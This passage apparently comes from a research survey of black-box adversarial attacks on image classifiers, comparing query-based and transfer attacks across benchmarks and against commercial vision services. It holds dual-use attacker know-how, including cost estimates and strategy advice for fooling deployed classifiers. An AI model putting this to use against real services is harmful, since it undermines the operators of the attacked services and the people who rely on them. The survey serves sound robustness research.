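### How query-based attacks work

A score-based attack uses the confidence scores that the victim returns. It tries to lower the margin

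Δ = p_y − max p_j

where p_y is the victim's probability for the correct class and the maximum is over the wrong classes. If the victim gives the correct class 0.70 and the best wrong class 0.20, the margin is 0.50. Once it falls below zero, the victim mislabels the image.

Some score-based attacks search at random. The Square Attack, a common baseline, changes a randomly placed square of pixels as far as the budget allows and keeps the change only if the margin falls. Others estimate a gradient. For a direction u and a small distance h, two queries give the slope

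[Δ(x + hu) − Δ(x − hu)] / 2h

Using two queries to estimate the slope for each of an image's 150,528 values would take 301,056 queries for one gradient, so query-based attacks that need gradients estimate the slope along a few directions instead.

A decision-based attack uses only the label that the victim returns. It starts from an image that the victim labels differently from the original, such as a photograph of something else, and moves it towards the original while keeping the label different. A binary search between the two images halves the interval containing the label boundary with each query, so ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the images. The attack then searches along the boundary for a point closer to the original. It succeeds only if it finds a misclassified image within ε of the original before the queries run out.

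The success of query-based attacks depends heavily on how much of the model's output the attacker can see. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers. They reported that the best label-only attack had a 20% success rate within 10,000 queries, while attacks that see every score almost always succeed within that limit. Commercial services usually fall between these cases, returning scores for only the top few labels. Suya and colleagues found just one attack designed for that situation. They adapted the Square Attack to it for targeted attacks and reached just over 30% success with up to 100,000 queries, but a label-only attack mostly did better, so it seems that nobody yet knows how to use partial scores well.

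### Why gradients and queries have no fixed exchange rate

A gradient evaluation on the surrogate gives the attacker 150,528 numbers, while a query to the victim returns only a few numbers or a single label. However, the query measures the victim directly. Further gradients describe the surrogate more accurately but can't show where the victim differs from it, so no number of them is equivalent to a query.

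The cost of computing a gradient depends on the attacker's hardware, while the victim model's owner sets the fee and rate limit for queries and may notice a suspicious series of them. Suya and colleagues describe two extremes of query access. In one, the model runs on the attacker's own machine inside a secure enclave, which hides its weights but allows unlimited queries. In the other, the model runs only on somebody else's computer, as a malware filter does, and never returns an answer to the attacker.

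Given prices, the earlier cost formula can compare the two kinds of attack in a particular case. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 images, GPU time costs $0.72 an hour, and the victim charges $1 per 1,000 queries and accepts ten queries per second. Assume also that PGN takes 0.40 seconds per image and succeeds on 73.8% of them, as in the tests by Niu and colleagues, and that the Square Attack takes an average of 2,317 queries per image and always succeeds, as in a test by Suya and colleagues.

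| Plan | Queries | Cost | Time | Images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGN only | 0 | $0.08 | 7 minutes | 738 |
| Square Attack only | 2,317,000 | $2,317 | 64 hours | 1,000 |
| PGN, then Square Attack on the failures | 608,000 | $608 | 17 hours | 1,000 |

The combined plan uses 1,000 queries to check PGN's images and about 607,000 on the 262 failures, assuming those images are no harder to attack than average. The success rates and query counts come from different victim models, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't predict the outcome of a real attack.

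At these prices, one query costs as much as five seconds of GPU time, enough for about 5,000 of PGN's gradient evaluations. If the query fee fell to a tenth, one query would cost as much as about 500 evaluations. If the service blocked the attacker after 1,000 queries, the Square Attack would not finish an average image.

Query counts also leave out local computation, which can be substantial if an attack uses surrogates to save queries. Suya and colleagues therefore want papers to report local runtime as well as the number of queries. They argue that transfer attacks should be compared by runtime instead of number of steps, because attackers care about what they can achieve in the time they have. In one targeted test, DIM with momentum did slightly worse than the SMI-FGSM attack after the same number of steps, but better after the same amount of time, because its steps took about half as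 long.

### What BlackboxBench found

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Of the query-based attacks, 16 use the classifier's scores and 13 use only its predicted labels.

On an ordinary ResNet-50, the success of score-based attacks depended mainly on the perturbation budget. The best of them fooled the network on 31% of images with ε = 1, while with ε = 32 the weakest reached 79% and all the others 100%. Given enough queries, almost all the untargeted attacks reached a high success rate, so they differed mainly in how many queries they took. For untargeted label-only attacks, Zheng and colleagues counted anything over 10,000 queries as a failure. For some images, no attack succeeded or success took a very large number of queries.

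The best untargeted transfer attack was SIA, which applies several different transformations to one image. Pairs of attacks that included SIA averaged 75.1%, and the best pair, SIA with an ensemble that averages logits, reached 78.5%. These averages cover many victim models, including a few adversarially trained ones, and the transfer attacks used a different set of 1,000 images than the query-based attacks did, so the difference between 78.5% and nearly 100% only roughly measures what queries add.

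The two kinds of attack also fail for different reasons. Images far from the victim's decision boundary are hard for a query-based attack, but the attacker can make more queries on them. The mismatch between surrogate and victim matters more in a transfer attack, and taking further steps on the same surrogate doesn't remove it.

Architecture doesn't reliably predict that mismatch. Zheng and colleagues tested all 144 pairings of 12 networks from four families. Attacks always transferred fairly well within a family, but transfer between families followed no simple rule. For instance, attacks transferred well between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer. Zheng and colleagues propose measuring similarity by comparing the perturbations that fool each network, but finding those perturbations for an unknown victim would itself take queries.

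A small budget can also change which transfer attack is best. DRA, the retrained surrogate that does so well in the 2026 benchmark at ε = 16, was one of four attacks in BlackboxBench whose success fell unusually fast as the budget shrank. All four try to change what the image appears to show, which takes larger perturbations than raising the loss. Results at 16 are therefore a poor basis for choosing a transfer attack when the budget is four levels.

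### Letting a surrogate guide the queries

Some attacks combine the two approaches by using a surrogate to reduce the number of queries. Some of these start the search from a transferred example, some search only along directions suggested by the surrogate's gradients, and others adjust the surrogate to match the victim's outputs. In BlackboxBench, the best score-based attack and the best label-only attack both use surrogates. GFCS, a method from Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), took a median of six queries and succeeded on 99.9% of images when attacking a VGG-16 with a ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The simplest combination can also work very well. Suya and colleagues attacked four surrogates first and ran the Square Attack only on the images that failed to transfer. This took an average of 117 queries per image, compared with 2,317 for the Square Attack alone and 1,242 for ODS-RGF, an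 earlier attack that used the same surrogates throughout its search.

The paper that introduced ODS-RGF compared it with the plain Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. ODS-RGF loses its apparent lead when the two attacks are compared under equal assumptions. Suya and colleagues use this example to argue that attacks should be compared only under the same threat model, meaning the same assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. They classify threat models by whether the attacker can query the victim, what the victim returns, how much data the attacker has, and how closely that data matches the victim's.

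If the images that did not transfer took the usual 2,317 queries each, the figure of 117 suggests that about 95% of the images transferred and needed only one query to confirm it. Let p be the share of images that transfer and Q the average number of queries for the rest. Trying transfer first takes 1 + (1 − p)Q queries per image, which is less than Q whenever p is greater than 1/Q. With Q = 2,317, trying transfer first saves queries if it succeeds on more than about one image in 2,300. An attacker who can query the victim should therefore nearly always try a transfer attack first, unless it requires an unusual amount of local computation.

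### TransferBench: do a few queries improve an ensemble?

It is less clear that a handful of queries can improve the transfer attack itself. Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *TransferBench*, examined ensemble attacks that claim high success after querying the victim only a few times. These methods repeat two operations:

1. Attack a weighted combination of the surrogates on the attacker's own hardware.
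2. Send the result to the victim and use the answer to adjust the weights or other settings of the ensemble.

Brau and colleagues criticised earlier studies for choosing surrogates that favoured the attacks, using weak victim models, and not checking whether the queries were necessary. The number of surrogates also varied among the eight methods they list. GFCS, for example, used four and BASES used 20. The earlier results for SEA showed how much a pool of 20 surrogates can gain over four fixed ones without any queries, so a difference between two of these methods could easily come from the size of their pools.

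TransferBench covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Brau and colleagues tested 15 attacks on 11 victims, eight of them on ImageNet, with the same query limits throughout. They recorded both the success rate and the average number of queries per success. On each dataset there are three scenarios:

- surrogates similar to the victim
- surrogates from different families than the victim
- robust victims

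The baselines include attacks that make no queries and a naive average that gives every surrogate equal weight.

The choice of surrogates mattered most. Success rates were high when the surrogates resembled the victim and fell sharply when they came from other families. With mismatched surrogates, the query-refining methods did worse than the baselines. Brau and colleagues conclude that similarity between surrogate and victim, rather than algorithm design, explains most of the gains in earlier papers.

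Refining the ensemble with queries never improved on the naive average. It worked better to leave the weights alone and use each query only to check whether the current example had succeeded. This comparison separates two benefits that the earlier studies had mixed together. An attacker who can check the result can stop at the first success, and so gets several attempts where an unqueried attack gets one. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

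1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.6, the chance that at least one of k = 5 attempts succeeds is 99%, even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. Real attempts on the same image are far from independent, so the gain is smaller, but comparing five attempts with one will still overstate the value of refinement.

Adjusting the weights may help so little because, with four surrogates, the attacker can change only the balance between four gradients. If none of them points in a direction that fools the victim, a combination of them is unlikely to do so, and a few answers from the victim don't add a new direction.

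In BlackboxBench, attacks that combine surrogates and queries were the best of the query-based group. The apparent conflict with TransferBench comes from the benchmarks' different baselines. BlackboxBench shows that a surrogate greatly helps an attack that would otherwise rely on queries alone. In TransferBench, the attack already has good surrogates, and adding a few queries barely helps. The TransferBench result also doesn't count against the combined plan of Suya and colleagues, because that plan uses queries for a full search on the images that fail to transfer.

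### Robust victims

No attack in TransferBench performed well against robust victims, which Brau and colleagues call an open problem. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) give detailed results for such victims in *RobustBlack*. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet images with ε = 4, a quarter of the usual budget, using surrogates with standard training. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the victim's label, so the victim's ordinary mistakes don't inflate the success rates.

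On an ordinary ResNet-50, LGV succeeded on 90.1% of images with a closely related WideResNet as its surrogate, ahead of the 79.0% they give for the Square Attack. Results on two adversarially trained networks were very different:

| Attack | What it uses | ResNet-50 (%) | Swin-L (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | surrogate | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| DIM | surrogate | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| LGV | surrogate | 2.9 | 1.0 |
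| BASES | ten surrogates and queries | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| TREMBA | generator and queries | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| SignFlip | queries (labels) | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Square Attack | queries (scores) | 16.1 | 8.7 |

The Square Attack did best on both networks but still failed on most images. Even white-box attacks succeeded on only 43.8% of images for the ResNet-50 and 26.0% for the Swin-L. BASES and TREMBA did barely better than pure transfer, although they also query the victim model. With four times as many queries, they still did far worse than on the ordinary network.

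Much of the difference came from the surrogates. When Djilani and colleagues used a robust surrogate instead, the success rate of an attack with Ghost Networks on Swin-L rose from 0.5% to 8.2%, almost matching the Square Attack without any queries. BASES rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, well above the Square Attack, though one of its added surrogates was an unusually close match to the victim, a smaller Swin trained with the same defence. The results still show that query-based attacks do better against a robust victim mainly when the attacker's surrogates are not robust.

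Robust surrogates are a poor choice for ordinary victims. They lowered the average success rate on the ordinary ResNet-50 by 35 points. An attacker therefore needs to know whether the victim is defended. Testing it with a few examples made with each kind of surrogate would probably be a better use of queries than adjusting ensemble weights.

A defence that combines a robust network with an ordinary one can be weak specifically against transfer attacks. One victim model of this kind ranks second on a public leaderboard for white-box robustness, but it did worse than older networks with plain adversarial training against several attacks, including MI-FGSM, DIM and BASES. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the attacks exploit its ordinary network, which resembles the surrogate models.

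### Tests on commercial services

In the largest study of commercial services, published in 2022, Mao and colleagues combined nine attacks with different surrogates to make 180 settings. They applied each setting to 200 photographs and sent the resulting 36,000 adversarial examples to Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud.

It was difficult even to define success. For a picture of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. None of these is wrong, and each service uses its own set of labels. Mao and colleagues listed by hand the acceptable labels for each of ten classes and ignored answers below a confidence threshold. They counted an image as misclassified if no acceptable label remained. They also counted how often the service returned the wrong class that the surrogate had predicted. The averages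 for ResNet surrogates were:

| Service | Misclassified (%) | Returned the surrogate's wrong class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 10.0 |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Alibaba | 6.4 | 9.7 |

Alibaba's second figure can be higher than its first because a service may return both the right label and the wrong one for the same image. The ranking also depends on the attacker's goal, since Baidu was easy to fool but rarely returned the surrogate's wrong class.

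The differences between attacks were large relative to these averages. FGSM scored seven points higher than the iterative PGD and twelve points higher than CW2, an optimisation attack that minimises the change to the image. The depth of the surrogate had no clear effect on object classification, and no architecture was consistently best. Earlier laboratory studies had favoured simple surrogates and VGG networks in particular, but the results on real services supported neither preference.

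These low averages understate what a competent attacker could achieve today. Mao and colleagues trained or fine-tuned their surrogates on only ten classes with about 500 images each, and none of the nine attacks used momentum or transformed the image. The 2025 tests by Niu and colleagues, described earlier, give a better idea of the present risk. In those tests, GGS removed about 74% of the correct answers that four commercial services had given, and PGN removed about 64%. The two studies used different images and definitions of success, so the improvement can't all be credited to better attacks.

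Both studies concern transfer attacks, so neither shows how many queries a query-based attack would need to do better on the same services. If the Square Attack needed no more queries than it did in the laboratory, running it on Mao and colleagues' 200 photographs would take about 460,000 queries per service and cost about $460 at the prices assumed above. That is affordable, but the service would notice 460,000 near-identical images much more easily than the 200 sent in a transfer attack.

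### When each approach is the better choice

A transfer attack that takes little compute is enough if the attacker wants any wrong label, has a surrogate similar to an undefended victim, and can accept some failures among many images. With a closely matched surrogate, LGV reached 90.1% success at ε = 4. BPA requires no training and also does well on ordinary networks at the usual budget, with only ten gradients per image. Transfer is also the only option if the victim never returns an answer.

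An attacker who doesn't query the victim model can't tell which images fooled it. Suya and colleagues found that success on the surrogates reaches 100% almost immediately, even when success on the victim is still low, and that the surrogates' loss is no more reliable a guide. One query per image removes this uncertainty, and TransferBench suggests it may be the most useful query an attacker can make.

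A full query-based attack is worth running if one particular image has to work or if no available surrogate resembles the victim. It also suits targeted attacks, because it can measure progress towards the chosen class on the victim itself. Even GGS rarely produced the chosen class by transfer. But a full query-based attack requires detailed scores and permission to send thousands of images. If the service returns only a label and stops at 10,000 queries, the 20% success rate reported by Suya and colleagues is lower than many untargeted transfer attacks achieve on ordinary victims. Against a robust victim, the attacker should look for a robust surrogate before starting a long series of queries.

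## What comparisons at equal budget show

Papers that introduce transfer attacks usually report large gains, but each uses its own settings, and the new attack often gets more computation than the attacks it beats. Since 2023, researchers have rerun dozens of published attacks with the same perturbation budget, images and networks, but rarely with the same number of gradient evaluations.

### How an unequal comparison arises

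Running an older attack with a library's default settings can easily weaken it. Variance tuning normally samples 20 neighbours at each of ten steps, for about 210 gradient evaluations. The version in the library adversarial-attacks-pytorch defaults to five neighbours and ten steps, for 60 evaluations, while the version in thu-ml's *Source code for ares.attack.vmi_fgsm* defaults to ten neighbours and 20 steps, for 220. If an experimenter used the first library's defaults to compare variance tuning with a new attack that takes 20 samples per step, variance tuning would get less than a third of the new attack's computation.

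The choice of baseline matters as much. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, note that many papers test a new idea only on top of I-FGSM. An idea that helps such a weak attack may add nothing to one that already uses momentum and random resizing. The choice of surrogates can also distort results. Yang and colleagues gained 33 points just by replacing the four surrogates that several earlier papers had used.

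Studies also differ in how they handle the attack's output. Wang and colleagues found that several feed the victim the raw floating-point values, although a real attacker would save an image file with whole pixel levels. If an attack takes ten steps of 1.6 levels and moves a pixel value up six times and down four times, the net change is 3.2 levels, and saving the file rounds it to 3. Rounding changes a pixel value by at most half a level, which hardly matters at ε = 16 but is an eighth of the budget at ε = 4. It affects the staircase method more than the plain sign. With 64 groups, the pixels with the smallest gradients move by 0.025 levels per step, so they move by at most 0.25 levels in ten steps, and rounding removes the change.

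How the victim model prepares an image also affects the results. A deployed ResNet-50 typically resizes a picture to 256 × 256 pixels and crops the centre to 224 × 224, but many papers skip this step. When Li and colleagues restored each victim's usual preparation, the average accuracy on I-FGSM examples made with ResNet-50 rose from 86.16% to 87.79%, so about one in eight of the attack's successes had depended on the missing resize and crop.

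Finally, two networks with the same name may have different weights. Wang and colleagues note that torchvision, a widely used model library, has retrained its ResNets with stronger data augmentation and that the new versions are more robust. They recommend the new weights for future tests.

### TA-Bench: one gradient per step for everyone

TA-Bench, an audit by Li and colleagues, includes more than 30 attacks. Its main tests use ten networks, and each serves in turn as the surrogate while the others are victims. Five are convolutional, four are vision transformers and one is an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. Every victim correctly labels all 5,000 test images when they are unaltered, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate the success rates. The budget is ε = 8, half the usual size, and every attack takes 100 steps of one level each.

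Another audit from about the same time covered 23 attacks and nine defences. Li and colleagues credit it with drawing attention to how visible the perturbations are. They also cite its point that any attack that transforms the image gets stronger if it averages gradients over several transformed copies. SIM and Admix do this in their original form and DIM doesn't, so comparing them as published mixes the effect of the kind of transformation with the effect of the number of gradients.

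TA-Bench separates these effects by allowing only one transformed copy per step, so every combination of update rule and transformation in this part of the audit uses 100 gradient evaluations. Li and colleagues tried the possible combinations on all ten surrogates and ranked them by the victims' average accuracy, where lower is better for the attacker.

The best combination reduced accuracy to 42.42%, which means that it fooled the victims on 57.6% of images. At each step it

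1. adds uniform random noise to the image,
2. drops random patches of the perturbation,
3. resizes and pads the image as in DIM,
4. shifts it by a random amount,
5. computes one gradient and adds it to the momentum.

Two of these ingredients come from attacks that normally need many gradients. Variance tuning creates its neighbours by adding random noise, and TA-Bench uses one per step instead of 20. The random shift replaces TIM's blurring of the gradient, which was meant to approximate shifting the image. Li and colleagues found that actually shifting the image works better, which supports the earlier doubt about TIM's derivation. The shift needs no extra gradients if the attack uses only one shift per step.

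Several published gains disappeared in this setting. The choice between three forms of momentum made almost no difference. The best combination used momentum guided by the previous step's gradient, and switching to NI-FGSM's or MI-FGSM's form raised accuracy only to 42.45% and 42.46%, respectively. NI-FGSM's lead over MI-FGSM, nearly two points at ten steps, shrank to a hundredth of a point. Adding SIM's brightness scaling or Admix weakened the best combination, raising accuracy to 43.12% and 44.11%, respectively.

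This doesn't prove that the published gains of SIM and Admix came entirely from their extra gradients. Li and colleagues found that the two methods stop helping once the attack also drops patches, so the transformations may have the same effect. But an attacker who already uses several random transformations has little reason to compute gradients for SIM's five copies at each step.

### The 2026 benchmark: equal steps, unequal samples

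Wang and colleagues test many more attacks with the same budgets, images, victim models and step counts, but the number of gradients per step varies between attacks. They call for papers to report how much computation attacks use, and they warn against comparing attacks from different categories, because an attacker can often combine them. But for someone with a fixed amount of computation, attacks from different categories are alternatives.

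Even with this head start, some attacks gained nothing from their additional work. The following averages exclude the surrogate, ResNet-50:

- PC-I-FGSM first runs an existing attack to predict where the image is heading and then corrects the step. It averages 33.2%, and MI-FGSM averages 33.1%.
- MaskBlock accumulates gradients over copies with different blocks hidden. It averages 36.9%, nearly nine points below DIM.
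- ATTA trains a network to find the transformation that most weakens the perturbation, and LPM searches for a mask with an evolutionary algorithm. They average 35.3% and 34.8%, about ten points below DIM, which only resizes and pads.

The benchmark also includes the Diversity Ensemble Method (DEM), a 2020 version of DIM that averages the gradient over several copies of the image, each resized by a different factor. DEM averages 65.5%, compared with 45.6% for DIM. Of the 15 newer image transformations in the benchmark, six do worse than DEM and three others beat it by less than a point. Random resizing, one of the first ideas in this field, thus does about as well as or better than most of its successors when it uses several gradients per step, though it doesn't match the best of them, such as BSR at 71.9% or OPS at 90.4%.

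### Success against gradient count

The next table lists the number of gradient evaluations and the success rate for each attack. The counts assume ten steps and the usual number of samples for each attack, such as five copies for SIM and 20 neighbours for variance tuning. The last column comes from older results that Wang, Yin and colleagues published with the code for the *TransferAttack* benchmark. Those tests used a smaller surrogate, ResNet-18, and a partly different set of victims. The averages cover the 11 victims other than the surrogate.

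| Attack | Gradient evaluations per image | 2026, all 13 (%) | 2026, without ResNet-50 (%) | Older results, ResNet-18 as surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 30.4 |
| I-FGSM | 10 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 18.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 38.3 | 33.1 | 35.8 |
| DIM | 10 | 49.6 | 45.6 | 50.5 |
| BPA | 10 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 48.4 |
| SIM | 50 | 47.9 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| EMI-FGSM | 110 | 54.7 | 50.9 | 44.3 |
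| Admix | 150 | 56.6 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| Variance tuning | 210 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 50.2 |
| MEF | 200 to 400 | 77.5 | 75.7 | 65.3 (as NCS) |
| PGN | 400 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 57.4 |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FGSM (one gradient), BPA (ten) and MEF are the only attacks in the table that no other attack beats with the same number of gradients or fewer. Every attack that uses more gradients than BPA but fewer than MEF transfers less well than BPA. PGN beats BPA by about four points but transfers less well than MEF, and neither version of MEF needs more gradients than PGN.

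BPA also compares well with attacks that are not in the table. Only 15 of the 46 gradient-based and transformation-based attacks in the benchmark have a higher average. Five of those 15 are gradient-based, and all five gather gradients from several points around the image.

DIM outperforms SIM with both surrogates, by 2.1 points with ResNet-50 and 2.5 with ResNet-18, using a fifth as many gradients. The margins are small but consistent. DIM does better on 11 of the 12 victims in the 2026 benchmark and on 9 of the 11 in the older results.

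BPA's lead over variance tuning is much less consistent. BPA is 15 points ahead with ResNet-50 but two points behind with ResNet-18. It may be less effective with a smaller network, as Wu and colleagues found for SGM. The two sets of results also use different images and victim models, so the surrogate may not be the only cause. Variance tuning uses 200 more gradients than BPA to gain those two points, and DIM matches variance tuning with just ten gradients.

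DHF, another attack that works inside the network, does best on ResNet-18 among the attacks that need little compute. It randomly alters the surrogate's high-level features and mixes them with those of the original image while computing the gradient. This adds some arithmetic but takes only one backward pass per step. DHF averages 53.9% in *TransferAttack*, slightly more than Admix, and 45.2% in the 2026 benchmark, about the same as DIM. An attacker with limited compute should therefore try BPA, DHF and DIM on a few local networks, which takes little time, instead of relying on one ranking.

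Some attacks are hard to place in the table. RAP normally starts its compute-heavy inner search at step 100, but the benchmark's standard run ends at step 10, so its 49.8% can't come from its published schedule. OPS clearly transfers best, at 90.4%, but the compute it needs depends on how many operators and random perturbations it samples.

### More steps instead of more samples

An attacker with 200 gradient evaluations per image can take 10 steps with 20 gradients each or 200 steps with one gradient each. A fair test of an attack that samples 20 points per step should therefore compare it with a simpler attack that takes more steps on the same budget.

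Extra steps achieve little for attacks without randomness. In the VGG-16 tests by Zhang, Yao and Wang, choosing the best step count improved MI-FGSM by only about one point, and I-FGSM gets worse with more steps. In TA-Bench, 100 steps of I-FGSM on ResNet-50 fooled the victims on only about 12% of images. Later gradients mostly come from the same place on the same surrogate's loss surface, so they repeat the surrogate's peculiarities instead of averaging them out.

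Random transformations change this, because every step then uses a new view of the image. Xie and colleagues found that DIM kept improving up to 31 steps on an ensemble of six networks, and the best combination in TA-Bench reached its 57.6% with 100 single-gradient steps. With a momentum factor of 1, T steps of N samples each add T × N gradients to the running total, however the attacker divides them up. Spreading them over more steps means that each gradient changes the image sooner, but the first few steps then rely on very few gradients.

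TA-Bench uses a step size of one level and a budget of eight levels, so a pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after eight steps. In the remaining 92 steps, it can only move back, and only if the accumulated gradient changes sign. Momentum makes sign changes rarer as the accumulated gradient grows, so the last steps probably matter less than the first.

SIM needs no further test, because DIM already beats it with a fifth of the computation. Variance tuning beats ten-step DIM by 3.2 points on ResNet-50, but it uses 21 times as many gradients. A fairer comparison would be DIM with 210 steps, which the benchmark doesn't include. DEM gives the best available hint of what DIM's transformation can do with more gradients, and it beats variance tuning by almost 17 points. Variance tuning's small advantage over DIM is therefore more likely due to its budget than its method.

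### What the additional gradients buy

An average over many victims hides large differences between types of network. The next table breaks down the 2026 results by victim, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. AT is the adversarially trained network, and RS is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Three convolutional (%) | Four transformers (%) | AT (%) | RS (%) | NRP (%) | DiffPure (%) |
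|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-FGSM | 10 | 64.0 | 19.8 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 60.1 | 38.3 |
| TIM | 10 | 47.9 | 18.5 | 41.7 | 32.5 | 56.6 | 32.3 |
| DIM | 10 | 64.8 | 40.5 | 41.4 | 28.8 | 58.3 | 19.9 |
| BPA | 10 | 92.1 | 58.0 | 43.9 | 33.2 | 76.9 | 29.4 |
| Variance tuning | 210 | 65.0 | 46.7 | 41.9 | 30.5 | 61.3 | 22.9 |
| BSR | several per step | 94.4 | 77.1 | 44.8 | 33.2 | 76.3 | 32.4 |
| PGN | 400 | 86.8 | 67.3 | 49.0 | 42.3 | 78.0 | 44.5 |
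| MEF | 200 to 400 | 93.6 | 81.6 | 47.6 | 41.2 | 81.6 | 44.3 |

On the convolutional networks, computing more gradients adds almost nothing once the attacker uses a good method that needs few of them. BPA is within 1.5 points of MEF and more than five points ahead of PGN, and DIM equals variance tuning. On the transformers, the attacks that compute more gradients do better. MEF leads BPA by almost 24 points, PGN leads BPA by nine, and variance tuning leads DIM by six.

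A plausible explanation is that BPA corrects faults in the gradient of a convolutional network, such as blocked ReLUs, and so recovers features that other convolutional networks share. Averaging over a wide neighbourhood removes more of what is specific to the surrogate, which matters more when the victim has a different design. The pattern is weaker with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, where PGN beats BPA by about seven points on convolutional networks and nearly eight on transformers, and variance tuning has no advantage over DIM on either.

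Changing the surrogate is another way to fool transformers. Li and colleagues report that transformers generally make better surrogates than traditional convolutional networks for methods that modify how the surrogate's gradient is computed. Switching from ResNet-50 to a standard ViT-B keeps the number of gradients the same but increases the computation, because each pass takes roughly four times as many operations. In the benchmark, LL2S, an attack that randomly varies the attention heads and tokens of a ViT surrogate, averages 73.6% on the other 12 victims, close to MEF's 75.7%. Against DiffPure, LL2S reaches 57.4%, which is higher than MEF's result.

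### How defences reorder the ranking

Attacks rank differently against defended victims. PI-FGSM and TIM do poorly on transformers, but their patchy noise helps against purification and smoothing. With ten gradients, PI-FGSM has the fifth-highest success rate against DiffPure among the 27 gradient-based attacks. It beats BSR on DiffPure and randomised smoothing, although BSR's overall average excluding the surrogate is more than 30 points higher. TIM equals BSR against DiffPure.

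The older ResNet-18 results also show this effect most clearly on randomised smoothing. TIM fools this defence on 32.5% of images and PI-FGSM on 31.9%, compared with 27.3% for BSR and 26.1% for variance tuning. An attacker who expects this kind of defence does not need BSR's many copies.

On the adversarially trained network, I-FGSM's 39.7% is a better baseline than zero, because it probably consists largely of ordinary mistakes. Above that baseline, DIM gains 1.7 points, BPA 4.2, MEF 7.9 and PGN 9.3. GRA is the best gradient-based attack on this network, at 49.7%. It averages nearby gradients and takes smaller steps where their signs keep changing. MEF, the best of these attacks overall, comes fourth here. None of them comes close to breaking the defence, and the additional gradients add only a few points.

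Other defences offer little protection against a good transfer attack. HGD misclassifies 76.3% of BPA's examples and 86.7% of MEF's, so it behaves much like an undefended classifier. NRP is less predictable. DEM's success rate against it is 59.3%, barely above MI-FGSM's 58.5%, even though DEM does about twice as well as MI-FGSM over all the victims. So an attack's success rate against one defence is weak evidence of its success rate against another, even when both defences clean the image.

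### Targeted attacks

A targeted attack has to move the image into one particular class, which takes far more steps than moving it out of the correct class. At the benchmark's 300 steps, even a targeted attack that computes one gradient per step needs more gradient evaluations than untargeted variance tuning.

The simplest targeted attack that still appears in benchmarks is the logit attack, which *TransferAttack* credits to Zhao and colleagues (2021). It replaces cross-entropy with the raw score of the target class. To see the difference, let z_t be the target's score and p_t its probability. Cross-entropy moves the image in the direction

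∇ log p_t = (1 − p_t) · ∇z_t − Σ p_j · ∇z_j

where the sum runs over all the other classes. The logit attack uses only

∇z_t

Once the surrogate assigns the target class a probability p_t of 0.99, the factor 1 − p_t is 0.01 and the cross-entropy gradient has almost vanished. The logit gradient doesn't include this factor, so the attack can keep raising the target class's logit for hundreds of steps.

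MI-FGSM complicates this explanation because it rescales every gradient to the same total size before adding it to the momentum. A small gradient therefore no longer contributes less, and the two losses differ mainly in gradient direction. Cross-entropy also lowers the scores of the classes that currently compete with the target on the surrogate. Another network may have different competing classes, so part of this change may not help the attack transfer.

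The argument for the logit attack was that it needs no training. The main alternatives at the time were generative methods such as TTP, which trains a network to produce perturbations whose features match those of the target class. Training a generator for one pass through ImageNet takes as many gradient evaluations as at least 4,000 logit attacks. An attacker who wants a different target for each image can't spread that computation over many images unless the generator handles many classes.

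In the older ResNet-18 results, this argument still looked reasonable. The logit attack put 9.3% of images into the chosen class on the 11 other victims, and TTP managed 13.3%. The current results are less kind to it:

| Attack | Gradient evaluations per image | All 13 (%) | Without ResNet-50 (%) | AT, RS, NRP and DiffPure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 300 | 14.8 | 11.2 | 0.1 |
| TTP | none after training | 29.9 | 26.5 | 1.0 |
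| CFM | 300 | 37.7 | 32.4 | 0.4 |
| OPS | more than 300 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 42.4 |
| M3D | none after training | 46.8 | 43.3 | 1.5 |
| L2T | more than 300 | 56.6 | 53.0 | 1.5 |

M3D is a newer generator, trained against two networks at once to reduce its dependence on either. It succeeds almost four times as often as the logit attack on victims other than ResNet-50. However, the logit attack's 14.8% may understate its potential, because it reaches the chosen class on only 57.2% of images on ResNet-50, the surrogate, compared with 99.0% on ResNet-18. Images that fail on the surrogate are unlikely to succeed elsewhere, so the attack probably needs more steps or different settings on ResNet-50.

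The broader argument for attacks without training has held up better than the logit loss. Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) randomly mixes the surrogate's features for the altered image with its features for ordinary photographs. The mixing requires no additional backward pass, and CFM beats TTP with both surrogates. It still trails M3D by 11 points, so a generator remains attractive for someone who wants many images misclassified as the same class.

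*Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Zhu, 2024) introduced L2T, which does best overall and beats M3D by almost ten points without training a generator. L2T learns a suitable combination of image transformations as the attack proceeds. This learning adds to the 300 gradients of a plain attack, and each further copy per step would add another 300. Its lead over DeCoWA, which warps the image, is large only in targeted attacks. L2T averages 74.5% to DeCoWA's 72.9% in untargeted tests, and 53.0% to 17.4% in targeted tests.

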